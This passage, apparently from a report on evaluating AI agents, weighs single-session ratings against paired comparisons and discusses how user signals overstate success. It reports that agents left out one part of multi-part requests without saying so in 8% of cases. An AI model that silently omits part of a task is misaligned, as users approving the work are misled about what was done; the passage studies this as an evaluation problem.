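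Single sessions are less precise than paired comparisons, but collecting more of them makes up for this. Arena counted 160,480 agent tasks in one week, while Computer Agent Arena's whole leaderboard is based on 2,201 votes. A single session needs one run instead of two, and nobody has to watch two replays. People can also work with the agent and correct it over many turns, which would be hard with two agents at once because each would soon need different instructions.

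However, each signal measures success only indirectly. If dissatisfied users tend to leave without clicking anything, confirmed success will overstate the success of the models that disappoint users most. Users may also approve incomplete work. Arena found that agents left out one part, without saying so, in 8% of requests that had several parts. A voter who saw a second agent deliver the missing part would be more likely to notice the omission.
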